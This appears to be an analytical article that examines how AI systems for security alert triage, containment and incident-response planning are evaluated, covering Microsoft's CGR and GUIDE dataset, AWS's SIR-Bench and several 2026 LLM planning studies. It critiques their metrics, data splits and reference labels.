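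The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort an alert by a series of simple tests and then vote on the answer. Microsoft trains it on 70% of the alerts, uses another 10% to choose settings such as the number of trees, and tests it on the remaining 20%. The split is stratified, so each part contains the same proportion of each action. Microsoft retrains the model every week.

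Once deployed, CGR processes new alerts every 15 minutes. It recommends an action only when the model's confidence passes a threshold intended to make 90% of recommendations correct. Separate rules written by security experts then identify the account, device or virtual machine to contain. The published scores therefore cover only the action class, so a correct prediction of "isolate device" counts as a match even if the rules select the wrong laptop.

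### What the 0.99 score measures

For the class "isolate device", precision is the share of the model's "isolate device" predictions for which the analyst did isolate a device. Recall is the share of the analysts' isolations that the model predicted. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

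In Region 2, for example, one of the 12 geographic regions in the study, about 166,000 alerts had recorded actions, and 86% of those actions were "contain account". A program that always answered "contain account" would match 86% of them without reading any alerts. Its precision for that class would be 0.86 and its recall 1, for an F1 of 0.92, but its F1 for the other two classes would be 0, so its macro-F1 would be only 0.31.

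Freitas and colleagues report a macro-F1 that rounds to 1 for Region 2 and averages 0.99 across regions. CGR clearly does much better than the constant answer, and a measure of agreement corrected for chance would also show the difference. But the task may still be easy, because each of the three actions applies to a different kind of object. An alert about a stolen password points to an account, and an alert about malicious software points to a device. Freitas and colleagues attribute the high score to the relative simplicity of choosing an action for a single alert. A lookup table of the most common past action for each detector would be a more demanding comparison than the constant answer. If the table also scored close to 0.99, the random forest would be adding very little.

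The biggest limitation is that Microsoft trained and tested the action model only on alerts that had a recorded action, so "do nothing" was never a possible answer. The test measures how well the model predicts which kind of containment the analyst chose, but an autonomous defender must first decide whether to contain anything. A model could get a perfect score and still propose containment for every harmless alert it received in service.

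### Why coverage fell to 62%

In use, CGR's action recommendations had an average coverage of 62% across regions. Freitas and colleagues say coverage was limited because analysts took no action on most alerts and because some alerts don't fit any of the three classes. For example, the right response to a malicious e-mail may be to delete it, but in 2024 Microsoft was still working on recommendations to delete e-mails, quarantine files and block addresses.

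The 0.99 and the 62% measure different things, so the gap between them is not a fall in accuracy. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system makes a recommendation, right or wrong. The paper's introduction calls the 62% "recall", which would mean that the model found 62% of the actions analysts took, but the explanation in the results section fits coverage better.

Neither number measures how often recommendations were right once CGR was deployed. The threshold is meant to make 90% of recommendations correct, so one in ten could still be wrong. An autonomous defender would carry out the wrong recommendations that an analyst can dismiss. For full automation, Freitas and colleagues give the much higher figure of 99% as an example. They also report that when users reacted to a recommendation, they confirmed it 89% of the time and dismissed it otherwise. That figure leaves out users who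 didn't react, and it covers all of CGR's recommendations, including its suggestions of similar past incidents.

### GUIDE, the public dataset

Microsoft published part of the data as GUIDE so that outside researchers can test their systems on it. GUIDE covers two weeks in Region 2 and about 6,100 organisations. It contains one million incidents made up of 1.6 million alerts, which are based on 13 million pieces of evidence such as files, addresses and accounts. The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists GUIDE as the largest public collection of alerts in its inventory but notes that GUIDE lacks the context of the investigations.

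Customers' analysts graded each incident as a true positive (a real attack), a benign positive (real activity that was only informational) or a false positive. The dataset's main task is to predict these grades. Only about 26,000 alerts, 1.6% of the total, also have a recorded response action. Treating the other 98.4% as decisions to do nothing would be a very strong assumption.

GUIDE can't support a replay that measures lead times. It gives the time of each alert but not of the analyst's action, and Microsoft added noise to the alert times to protect customers' privacy. One column also holds the "final verdict of threat analysis", which may have come after the analysts had to decide.

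The CGR tests don't score timing either. A recommendation would count the same whether it arrived an hour before the analyst acted or an hour after. The action test also treats each alert separately, so the difficulties that follow a divergence point never arise. It therefore can't show whether the system would choose a sensible second action after its first.

### Missed attacks in the triage results

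CGR has a second random forest that predicts the grade of a whole incident. An error here could matter more than a wrong action class, because analysts may close an incident that the software calls harmless. Freitas and colleagues published the full results for the Region 2 test set, with totals added here:

| Analysts' grade | Predicted true positive | Predicted benign positive | Predicted false positive | Total |
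|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 | 1,149 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 | 4,855 |
| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 | 3,156 |
| Total | 1,057 | 5,139 | 2,964 | 9,160 |

The model agreed with the analysts on 8,546 incidents, or 93%. It gave one of the two harmless grades to 220 real attacks (the sum of the 170 and the 50 in the top row). Freitas and colleagues call this error rare, at 2.4%, which is 220 divided by all 9,160 incidents. But seven out of eight of those incidents were not attacks, so even a model that dismissed every attack would have an error of only 12.5% by this calculation.

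Dividing by the 1,149 real attacks gives 19%, so the model missed almost one attack in five. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of alert triage with language models, uses this second calculation and calls the result the false-negative rate. Recall for attacks is therefore 81%.

The choice of denominator matters just as much for false alarms. The model called 128 harmless incidents attacks, which is 1.6% of the 8,011 harmless incidents but 12% of the 1,057 incidents it called attacks. If the analysts' grades are correct, a defender that contained something in each of those 1,057 incidents would be wrong about one time in eight.

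These error rates come from a test in which the model had to grade every incident. In actual use, the 90% threshold limits triage recommendations to 41% of incidents and leaves the rest to analysts, so the product probably dismisses fewer than 19% of attacks by mistake.

### What a recorded action proves

A record shows that someone took an action, but whether the action was right depends on who took it and why. Practices also differ between organisations. For example, the security team in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025) labels an alert as an attack only if the malicious action succeeded, while another team might also use that label for failed attempts.

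Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, measured how much such habits matter in GUIDE. The grades had 1.50 bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and knowing only which organisation an incident came from removed 1.03 of those bits. Several large organisations had each given all their incidents the same grade. Within an organisation, looking up its analysts' past grades for the same detector gave the right grade 91% of the time. For organisations the method had not seen, predictions from the alert data were no better than always guessing the most common grade. Liu and Wang concluded that the grades reflect each organisation's policy, and paused their planned study of GUIDE. They measured grades, not containment actions, but the same analysts recorded both, so the actions may well follow local policy too.

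Missing actions are even harder to interpret. An analyst may have looked at an alert and judged it harmless, or nobody may have looked at it. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) cites internal measurements that an organisation can face up to 232 incidents a day and that 51% of them are never resolved. Analysts may also have acted outside the product, for instance by phoning an employee to ask them to unplug a laptop. Because analysts choose which alerts to act on, the alerts with recorded actions are not a random sample. Studies of doctors' decisions have the same problem. A tester who excludes the alerts without actions can't measure wrongful containment, but one who counts them as correct decisions to do nothing penalises a defender for containing an attack that the analysts never noticed.

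Scoring defenders by their agreement with analysts can rank a worse defender above a better one. Suppose analysts choose the right action in 90 of 100 cases. A defender that is always right agrees with them in only 90 cases, while one that copies every analyst decision, including the 10 errors, agrees in all 100.

Analysts make many errors, at least on some tasks. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested 167 professional analysts on e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Security researchers had established the correct answers in advance. Analysts working without help found 79% of the malicious e-mails, but only 42% of the e-mails they called malicious were.

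Another group in Bono's trial saw verdicts from Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, some of which he had deliberately made wrong. When the agent called a malicious e-mail harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the e-mail 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working alone. When it called a harmless e-mail malicious, they were not significantly more likely to make the same mistake. The trial used only 11 different malicious e-mails, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, if analysts can see a tool's recommendations, some of their decisions will repeat its errors, which makes their records less reliable as correct answers. CGR learns from new records every week, so it could learn its own mistakes from analysts who accepted them.

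### Does the test set contain near-copies of the training data?

A stratified split keeps class proportions the same in the training and test sets, but it doesn't separate the past from the future. The test set may contain an alert from a Tuesday while the training set contains almost identical alerts from Monday and Wednesday. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding such faults, distinguishes two problems: the model may learn from information that did not yet exist at the time of the prediction, and a near-copy in the training data can make a test case artificially easy.

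Both could affect CGR's scores. For triage, Microsoft kept at most 1,000 incidents with the same combination of detectors and the same grade, which limits repetition but still allows hundreds of near-copies. It did not thin out the alerts for the action model. Freitas and colleagues also describe no step that keeps alerts from one incident on the same side of the split. If an intruder's use of one account raised ten alerts and the analyst's containment of that account became the label for all ten, the model could be trained on seven of them and tested on the other three. Microsoft also condensed the columns before the split, using all the data, including the future test cases, although this probably matters less.

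GUIDE's own split, 70% for training and 30% for testing, never divides an incident between the two sets. But Microsoft stratified the split by organisation, detector and grade, so most organisations and detectors in the test set also appear in the training set. Liu and Wang's simple lookup did well under those conditions.

Freitas and colleagues did not publish results for a chronological split, in which the model trains on earlier alerts and predicts later ones, so we don't know how close to 0.99 it would score on one. The drop can be large in other kinds of data. In *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a random forest that looks for attacks in water-quality readings had a macro-F1 of 0.976 with a random split and 0.341 with a chronological one. Those sensors took a reading every second or two, so neighbouring readings were almost identical, whereas security alerts probably repeat less closely. *How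 Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) raises the same concern about intrusion-detection software, because a random split hides the changes a system faces after deployment.

Some of the benefit from repetition would carry over to live use, because the same detectors will keep raising similar alerts and a model that has learned the usual response will often be right. The score is most misleading for new detectors, new customers and new kinds of attack, where an organisation would most need to know whether it can trust a defender.

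Because CGR is trained weekly, a better test could train the model on everything up to a given Sunday, predict the following week's actions, and then move both periods forward by a week and repeat. The tester should also report separate results for detectors absent from the training period. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, warns that a chronological split isn't sufficient if researchers use the test period to choose thresholds or settings. For CGR, that means using only earlier weeks to set the 90% threshold.

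### Later work on GUIDE and Microsoft's newer agents

The CGR results describe random forests from 2024, and both the attacks and Microsoft's products have changed since then. In July 2026, *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim) added a new set of labels to GUIDE. Security experts reviewed the incidents of 499 organisations and, without seeing any software's ranking, ranked the 20 in each that analysts should investigate first, 9,980 in total. The new labels come with a train-test split by organisation, so a model can't do well by learning the habits of an organisation that appears in the test.

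On these labels, a public version of Microsoft's ranking method reached 98.9% precision on the ten highest-ranked incidents. The full version reached 92.8% on customers' current incidents. Freitas and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly, because GUIDE is a fixed snapshot from a time when customers used fewer custom and third-party detectors. The experts ranked urgency and did not choose containment actions, but the same procedure could produce better reference answers for an autonomous defender. Experts who had not seen the defender's proposals would decide what, if anything, to contain in each incident.

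Microsoft's newer agents investigate as well as classify. The Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which Freitas and Gharib described in May 2026, uses language models to search for parts of an attack that existing alerts missed. It then writes a new alert with suggested actions, such as isolating a device or resetting a password. Over 120 days, 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts and marked 80.1% as correct. They judged whether each alert was real, so the figure doesn't measure the quality of the suggested actions. Investigating a single incident took a median of 28 minutes, about as long as the intruders in Microsoft's example took to start encrypting machines.

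In November 2026 Microsoft released a larger group of security agents called Perception. Four of its defensive agents are now generally available (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*), including one that assesses alerts and another that investigates attacks (Business Standard, *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*). Customers can set the incident conditions that trigger automated responses, but their security teams must still approve high-impact actions.

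## Amazon's SIR-Bench: past incidents rebuilt in the cloud

GUIDE gives a system under test a fixed set of evidence for each alert. The system can't look up what else an account did that day, because the dataset contains only what Microsoft published. An organisation can keep its own logs, but they eventually expire. Datadog, whose agent investigates software failures rather than attacks, found that its engineers couldn't replay old investigations once the underlying data was gone.

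A tester can instead recreate the incident on fresh systems and let the defender investigate the new evidence. Begimher and colleagues did this for SIR-Bench, which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, produced in April 2026. It contains 794 test cases based on 129 anonymised patterns from real incidents. In each case, an agent receives an alert, searches for evidence, decides whether the alert points to a real attack or is a false alarm, and reports its findings.

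### How AWS restages an incident

AWS's replay framework, Once Upon A Threat, builds a cloud environment like the one in the original incident and runs the attack steps in order. The cloud's own logging records the steps as it would a real intrusion. Security engineers label the findings that a good investigation should produce. A language model generates variants of the incident patterns, and Begimher and colleagues rejected about 15% of these variants.

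The following example comes from AWS's advertising for a product, not from SIR-Bench. An employee's access key appears in a public code repository, and an intruder uses it to create a new role with its own permissions and to start machines. To restage this, a tester would create an account and a key, then run a script that uses the key to repeat the intruder's steps. The evidence would be in CloudTrail, AWS's log of the commands that people and programs send to manage their cloud resources.

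SIR-Bench's 794 cases come from 129 patterns, an average of about six cases per pattern. An agent that recognises one version of the leaked-key attack will probably recognise the others, so the results are less certain than they would be with 794 separate incidents. If an agent always gave the same answer to every version of a pattern, the margin of error would be about two and a half times as wide.

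### What restaging gains and loses

Restaging protects customers' privacy, because the tester needs only the pattern of the incident, not the original logs. It also gives the agent an account to search, where it can list users and machines or look up any command in CloudTrail, including evidence that the original investigators never thought to save. The tester also knows which steps the attacker took, because the tester ran them.

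ALERT-BENCH, the test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, is a compromise between restaging and a fixed dataset. Its testers feed recorded logs through Wazuh, a security monitoring system, and give the agent one alert and a search tool. The agent can run new searches on the old data, but it can't retrieve anything the original systems did not record.

A rebuilt incident mainly lacks the normal activity that surrounded the original. In a working account, an intruder's commands are mixed with those of employees and automated programs, but a test account contains little else unless the tester adds it. AWS's product checks spending for unusual patterns, and a few unauthorised machines would be much easier to detect in an otherwise idle account. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added so much normal activity to 56 reconstructed attacks that attack records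 made up less than 0.07% of the total. However, they used software to generate the logs from published reports instead of carrying out the attacks, so their evidence depends on how well the software imitates real systems.

Restaging an incident also loses its original timing. The HSE's attacker did nothing significant for five weeks, but a script that compresses time would continue almost immediately. An agent could then connect the first infection with the later activity more easily than the HSE's staff could. SIR-Bench can't measure lead time, because the original intervals are gone and no human responders worked on the staged attack. It also has no documented response to compare with the agent's proposals.

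SIR-Bench doesn't test containment. The agent can recommend revoking the wrong key without affecting its verdict on the alert. A tester could use a restaged incident to test containment by pausing the script, revoking the key, and then resuming it to see which of the remaining steps fail. But unlike the agent that attacked Hugging Face, a fixed script wouldn't look for another way in, so the test would probably overstate the benefit of containment.

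### The verdicts and the human comparison

Begimher and colleagues tested their own SIR agent, which recognised 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. The agent uses the same data sources as AWS's commercial investigation product, but the researchers do not identify it as that product.

Begimher and colleagues say that human analysts recognise 85 to 90% of attacks and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. The agent appears to be better than people at the first task and about equal at the second. But the human figures come from operational data, not from analysts working on the same 794 cases. Real cases are noisier, and analysts have many to handle. The correct answer is also less certain in an operational record than in an attack the tester staged. A fair comparison would give the staged cases to analysts with the same tools and a time limit. Bono's phishing trial came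 closer to this.

Begimher and colleagues also combine the agent's rates for recognising attacks and rejecting false alarms into a single score, which they report as 0.942. The formula printed in the April 2026 paper gives about 0.75. With the two rates swapped, it gives a result close to the reported score, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula rather than the calculation. Swapping the rates changes the result because the score gives one much more weight than the other. For example, a harmonic mean (the kind of average used for F1) with weights of nine to one is 0.94 if recognising attacks gets the larger weight and 0.75 if rejecting false alarms does. The two separate rates are easier to interpret than either version of the score.

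The false-alarm results contain a smaller discrepancy. The paper's rates for individual categories average about 69%, but its overall rate is 73.4%. Either the overall rate gives more weight to some categories, or one of the figures is wrong.

### New findings, and a table that doesn't add up

An agent can often guess the right verdict by restating the alert more confidently. To detect this, SIR-Bench separates findings already in the alert from new ones that the agent has to discover. For example, if an alert reports a login with a leaked key, a role that the intruder created afterwards is a new finding.

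The SIR agent averaged 5.67 new findings per real attack and covered 41.9% of the new findings the engineers expected. If both averages describe the same cases, the engineers expected about 13 or 14 new findings per attack. The paper introduces these results as a comparison with human analysts, but its table includes figures only for the agent, so it's unclear whether a person would find more.

The results differed widely by type of attack:

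| Measure | Unauthorised access | Brute force (password guessing) | Misconfiguration | Malicious file execution | Overall, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected new findings covered | 41.9% | 35.7% | 25.2% | 18.0% | 41.9% |
| Cases with at least 3 | 75.0% | 75.6% | 54.9% | 42.6% | 64.6% |
| Cases with at least 5 | 61.2% | 42.2% | 37.8% | 7.4% | 68.4% |
| Cases with at least 7 | 47.9% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 1.9% | 47.4% |

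The last column can't be a summary of the others. Its 68.4% for at least five findings is higher than any category's figure and higher than the 64.6% for at least three, although every case with five findings also has three. The column probably mixes results for real attacks and for all cases. The overall coverage of 41.9% is equally suspicious, because it equals the best category's figure while the other three are well below it. The differences between categories may still be real, but the overall figures need correcting before anyone uses them to compare agents.

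Begimher and colleagues attribute the poor result for malicious files to the limits of CloudTrail, which records commands sent to the cloud service but not programs running or files changing on a machine. The HSE's first warning, Cobalt Strike on a workstation, was the kind of evidence CloudTrail doesn't record. If the engineers expected findings that CloudTrail couldn't reveal, even a perfect agent would score below 100%. Begimher and colleagues plan to add logs from the machines.

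SIR-Bench also checked whether the agent used the right tools. The agent called every expected tool in every investigation, so this measure couldn't distinguish a careful investigation from a routine one. SIR-Bench now treats it as optional and recommends it mainly for testing weaker models.

### Matching findings by their wording

To count findings, SIR-Bench checks whether a sentence in the agent's report describes the same thing as a sentence in the engineers' list. It uses ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap designed for judging summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two sentences share in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that series has *L* words and the sentences have *m* and *n* words, the usual score is 2*L* / (*m* + *n*), which ranges from 0 to 1. SIR-Bench counts a score above 0.42 as a match.

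Suppose the engineers expect "the attacker created an access key for user backup", which has nine words. An agent that writes "the attacker created an access key for user billing" shares eight of them in order and scores 16/18, or 0.89, which counts as a match even though the user is wrong. An agent that writes "new credentials appeared on the backup account" has probably found the right key, but it shares only "the" and "backup" and scores 4/16, or 0.25, which does not count as a match. The first answer is far worse for an autonomous defender, which would disable the wrong account.

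Begimher and colleagues tested many thresholds against human decisions about which sentences matched. They chose 0.42 because the program agreed with people most often at that value, 91.3% of the time. It may agree somewhat less often on new sentences, because they chose the threshold to suit these ones. The figure also depends on how many of the sentence pairs were true matches. If 85% were not, a program that never found a match would agree with people 85% of the time.

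The coverage score also favors longer reports. The program compares each expected finding with every claim in the report, so more claims mean more chances to match, and adding wrong claims doesn't lower the score.

Begimher and colleagues tried using a language model for this task because it can compare meanings instead of words. They dropped it because people often disagreed with its decisions, while ROUGE-L was fast, cheap and always gave the same answer. They do use a language model to judge whether the evidence supports the verdict. This judge assumes that no security activity occurred unless concrete evidence shows otherwise, so an agent gets no credit for calling something an attack on a hunch. The method offers less protection against unsupported dismissals, because they match the judge's starting assumption.

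APTInvestBench avoids the problem of wording by checking which log records a report cites. If one record shows that process 412 created a file and another shows that process 412 was the web server, an agent must cite both to establish that the web server created the file. With complete logs, 70.1% of the attack actions needed at least two records, and 63.4% could be established by more than one combination, any of which counted. The scoring also leaves out actions that the available logs can't establish. SIR-Bench would need the same exclusion before its 18.0% for malicious files could be interpreted.

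Across 11 language models, the agents retrieved enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the provable actions but cited enough for only 25.0%. Many of their failures therefore came from not citing evidence they had already retrieved. This matters if a person has to check the report, but a defender that acts on its own might still use evidence it didn't cite.

### When a verdict triggers containment

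Begimher and colleagues assume that a false alarm does no direct harm, which is reasonable for an agent that only investigates. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, while a missed attack may continue for weeks. AWS describes its investigative agent as leaving containment decisions to customers, so a person can still reject a mistaken verdict.

The assumption fails if software contains a target whenever the agent reports an attack. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 alerts, 50 of which are real attacks. At SIR-Bench's rates, the agent would recognise about 49 of the attacks but mistake 253 of the 950 false alarms for attacks. About 84% of the resulting containments would be wrongful, even if the agent picked the right target in every real attack. If half the alerts were real, more than one containment in five would still be wrongful. AWS warns that its automated procedure for isolating a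 machine can disrupt a customer's services or make them unavailable.

Customers can already connect verdicts to automatic actions. According to Help Net Security's *AWS wants GuardDuty to automate the first steps of threat investigations* (2026), another AWS agent, then in public preview, can send its risk and confidence scores to automation tools. A customer could set such a tool to isolate any machine above a certain score. AWS's own response service restricts automatic action more. According to AWS's *Contain*, automatic containment is off by default, and customers who enable it can require approval each time, allow it for confirmed compromises, or allow it for suspected compromises that AWS's engineering team first finds highly likely.

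After reaching a correct verdict, the defender still has to decide what to do next. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this step separately in *SecRespond*. They attacked ten cloud hosts, which they chose to resemble 372 real compromises. They gave 23 language models a copy of each host's disk and its security alerts, and asked for a report and a repair plan. Three other models graded the answers against 280 checkpoints written by security experts. Using three graders reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but not of errors that all three share.

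Every model in SecRespond was better at finding problems than at planning repairs, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 34.7 percentage points. The agents usually proposed the obvious first repair but left others out. They were also worse at finding the mechanisms that let an intruder return (58.8% on average) than at finding the intrusion itself (75.4%). An agent could therefore recognise an attack, isolate the host and reconnect it with the intruder's way back still in place. Nobody carried out the repair plans, so the scores don't account for any damage the repairs might have done.

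## Recovery plans scored on 25 logged attacks

SecRespond's graders marked each repair plan against a checklist, whereas Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, count the actions a plan needs to restore the network after an attack. Their system reads an incident's logs and a description of the network, then proposes one response action at a time. On 25 incidents from four public datasets, they report recovery times up to 30% shorter than those of leading models from 2025. Nobody carried out the actions, so these times were calculated with a scoring rule rather than measured.

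### Choosing an action or abstaining

The system uses a small version of the language model DeepSeek-R1. At each step, the model writes three candidate actions, such as isolating a database server, blocking an address or changing the firewall rules. It then predicts how much longer recovery would take after each one. If the predictions are close together, the system chooses the action with the shortest predicted time.

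If the predictions are far apart, the system abstains. It then gets feedback on the action it would have chosen, adds that feedback to the model's instructions and generates three new candidates. The feedback could come from a security expert or from trying the action on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network.

The reasoning is that a model that contradicts itself is more likely to be wrong. Let *T*₁ to *T*ₙ be the predicted remaining times for *n* candidates and *M* their average. The spread of the predictions is

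*V* = [(*T*₁ − *M*)² + … + (*T*ₙ − *M*)²] / *n*

and the consistency score is exp(−*βV*). The score is 1 if all the predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant *β* sets how quickly the score falls. Hammar and colleagues set *β* to 0.9, and their system abstains if the score is 0.9 or lower.

Suppose the model predicts that recovery will take 5, 5 and 6 more actions after the three candidates. The spread is 0.22, so the score is exp(−0.2), or 0.82, and the system abstains because of a one-action difference. Three whole numbers can't score above 0.82 unless they are identical, so with whole-number predictions the system would act only when all three candidates were tied, and it breaks ties at random. Predictions averaged over several simulations can differ by fractions and still pass. The paper's example of similar estimates, 10, 12 and 11, scores 0.55, well below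 the threshold.

A wide spread may also reflect a real difference between the candidates. If one action would end the attack quickly and the other two would achieve nothing, an accurate model's predictions would differ widely, and the system would reject the good action along with the bad ones. Three useless actions that all received the same mistaken prediction would score 1. In the experiments, the system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary.

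### What the guarantee assumes

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it doesn't reduce the expected time to recovery. Examples are patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist and shutting down a machine that had no part in the attack. The researchers prove that the threshold can limit the risk of such actions.

To set the threshold, they collected 100 sets of candidates, checked by hand that the action the system would have chosen from each set was useless, and calculated each set's consistency score. If a new useless case comes from the same distribution as these 100, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 101. For a 5% limit, the threshold is the 96th lowest of the 100 scores, and the new case has a 5/101 chance of exceeding it, just under 5%.

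The proof assumes that the cases are independent and that the test cases resemble the calibration cases. A new kind of attack could break that assumption, and so could the feedback, because it changes the instructions the model uses to generate its next candidates. Each new round also gives a useless action another chance to pass. If the model produced a useless action in each of three independent rounds, and each action had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 14%.

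When the assumptions hold, the guarantee means that, on average, at most 5% of the candidate sets that would lead to a useless action pass the threshold. The share of useless actions among those chosen can still be higher than 5%, because it also depends on how many good sets pass. Suppose 50 of 100 candidate sets would lead to a useless action. On average, up to 2.5 of them would pass. If 2.5 passed along with only 10 of the 50 good sets, one chosen action in five would be useless. In the experiments, however, abstention reduced the share of useless actions from 6% to 2%.

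A separate proof about learning from feedback assumes that the feedback is an unbiased measurement of how much time an action saves. But in the experiments, the feedback was a written explanation of why the action was or wasn't effective.

### Reference plans written after the attack

The four datasets contain logs of attacks that researchers staged under controlled conditions, including ransomware, attempts to overload a service and break-ins through known software flaws. The original logs marked activity as harmless or malicious but included no response plans, so Hammar and colleagues wrote them by hand, using each dataset's record of when the attack happened, which machines it involved and how it worked. They knew the whole attack before writing each plan, unlike the analysts whose actions at the time Microsoft used as its reference.

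One reference plan deals with ransomware on a Windows XP server:

1. Unplug the server and block the outside address it contacts.
2. Check the network traffic for other machines contacting that address.
3. Copy the server's hard drive as evidence.
4. Wipe the drive.
5. Upgrade all the servers to a modern operating system.
6. Restore the data and reconnect the server.

As with SIR-Bench, there is no documented response and no lead time to calculate. The model also reads the logs as one block of text instead of receiving each alert as it arrived.

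### How a plan gets a recovery time

An incident counts as recovered when the plan has contained the attack, established its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, prevented a repeat and restored service. Recovery time is the number of actions needed to meet all six conditions, which is 6 for the ransomware plan. The other two metrics are the percentage of ineffective actions (those that are useless or include unnecessary steps) and the percentage of plans that never recover the incident.

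During planning, the system stops when the language model predicts that the task is complete. Scoring needs a separate judgement of whether each action helped, but Hammar and colleagues do not say who or what made that judgement, or who wrote the feedback. If the feedback drew on the reference plans, the system received hints about the answers, and its competitors did not.

The scoring rule also doesn't account for how long actions take. In the ransomware plan, upgrading every server counts as one action, and so does unplugging a cable while adding a firewall rule. A plan can therefore get a shorter recovery time by combining several steps into one action, even if the work takes just as long.

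*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026), which describes a predecessor built by the same researchers, shows how much this simplification leaves out. In one example, four actions take 1, 120, 25 and 5 minutes, with the 120 minutes spent copying evidence. The predecessor's tests would count these actions equally, because they gave each action a time of 1, or 2 if it included superfluous steps. Under that rule, wrongly containing a working server adds no more time than running a redundant scan.

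### Where the 30% comes from

The newer system's recovery time averaged 12.02, 26% lower than the 16.21 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three competitors. The 30% figure matches the comparison with OpenAI's o3, which averaged 17.28 in the predecessor's tests. Gemini's average is identical in both papers, so Hammar and colleagues probably reused the competitors' results.

The predecessor's results on the same four datasets show how uneven the advantage was:

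| Dataset | Predecessor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 | 14.22 | 19.51 | 18.42 | 14.39 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 12.78 | 13.08 | 12.71 | 13.34 |
| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 | 14.41 | 15.53 | 19.09 | 19.19 |
| CSLE-IDS-2024 | 12.41 | 16.71 | 18.90 | 21.42 |
| Average | 13.46 | 16.21 | 17.28 | 17.09 |

The predecessor was almost level with DeepSeek-R1 on CTU and slightly worse than o3 on CIC. Its largest lead over the best competitor, 4.3 actions, was on CSLE, a dataset that Hammar had helped create.

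The training data may explain part of that lead. Hammar and colleagues ran attacks on their own test network to produce 500 training examples, then used Gemini and o3 to expand them to 68,000. The attacks on the test network included three software exploits that also appear in CSLE. The newer system uses a model trained the same way, so the overlap affects its results too.

Training also taught the model how to phrase its answers. Before training, it usually chose the right type of action, but only 16% of its actions matched the reference in a validation set, compared with 89% afterwards. Hammar and colleagues conclude that training helped mainly by making the model follow the style of the training examples more closely. The competitors had no such training, so they may have lost points for describing sensible actions differently.

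The percentages of ineffective actions don't provide independent support, because in all 20 results behind the table they are about 5 less than the recovery time. The predecessor's averages are 8.4 and 13.46, for example, and Gemini's are 11.12 and 16.21. Real percentages would be unlikely to follow this pattern. The figures are more likely counts of wasted actions, and the recovery time adds about five useful ones. If so, well over half of the predecessor's average recovery time was wasted.

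The failure rates were 3.0% for the predecessor and 3.3% for Gemini. Over 125 attempts (five runs of 25 incidents), that difference is less than one failure.

Hammar and colleagues present both systems as support for human operators. In Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations*, Hammar advises operators to check the suggested actions against the available evidence.

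### Planning with an internal model of the network

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes a related agent that plans further ahead. It represents the incident as six yes-or-no values, one for each recovery condition. For each of three candidate actions, it simulates three complete recoveries by predicting how these values and the network's alerts would change. It then chooses the action whose simulated recoveries score best on average. If the predicted alerts differ too much from those in the log, the agent uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to generate another explanation of the attack and plans again.

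This agent uses a language model to predict the outcome of each action, whereas a simulator of an industrial plant can calculate it from equations. The model predicted all six values correctly in 98% of 17,600 test examples. However, those examples came from the same collection as the training data, most of which Gemini and o3 had written, so the result is weak evidence of how a real network would respond. Predictions of alerts during normal activity were much weaker, with an F1 score of 0.57.

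Gao and colleagues report recovery up to 23% faster than the same three competitors. They count one unit for each action, another if the action is superfluous, and 20 in total if the plan fails. A plan that succeeds after 21 units therefore scores worse than one that fails. GPT-5.2 judged the actions by comparing them with the reference plans, but it also helped the agent interpret the attacks, so it may have favoured plans based on its own suggestions. Comparing the 23% with the 30% doesn't show which system is better, because the scoring rules differ.

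The agent's instructions also include a description of the incident, which a defender might not have during an attack. In the published example, the description names the infected server and the ransomware. Even with this help, the agent took an average of 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan, and the recovery time doesn't include those minutes.

### How much 25 incidents can show

The error bars in these studies come from five runs with different random seeds, so they show how much a system's results vary when it repeats the same incidents. They don't cover how much the results might change with 25 other incidents, and more runs wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

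In the table, the predecessor's lead over Gemini was 5.29, 0.30, 1.12 and 4.30 actions on the four datasets, an average of 2.75. As a rough check, treating the datasets as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1.1 to 6.6. The interval includes zero, so these averages alone can't rule out that the two systems would perform equally well on other datasets. Results for individual incidents would give a better estimate than four averages.

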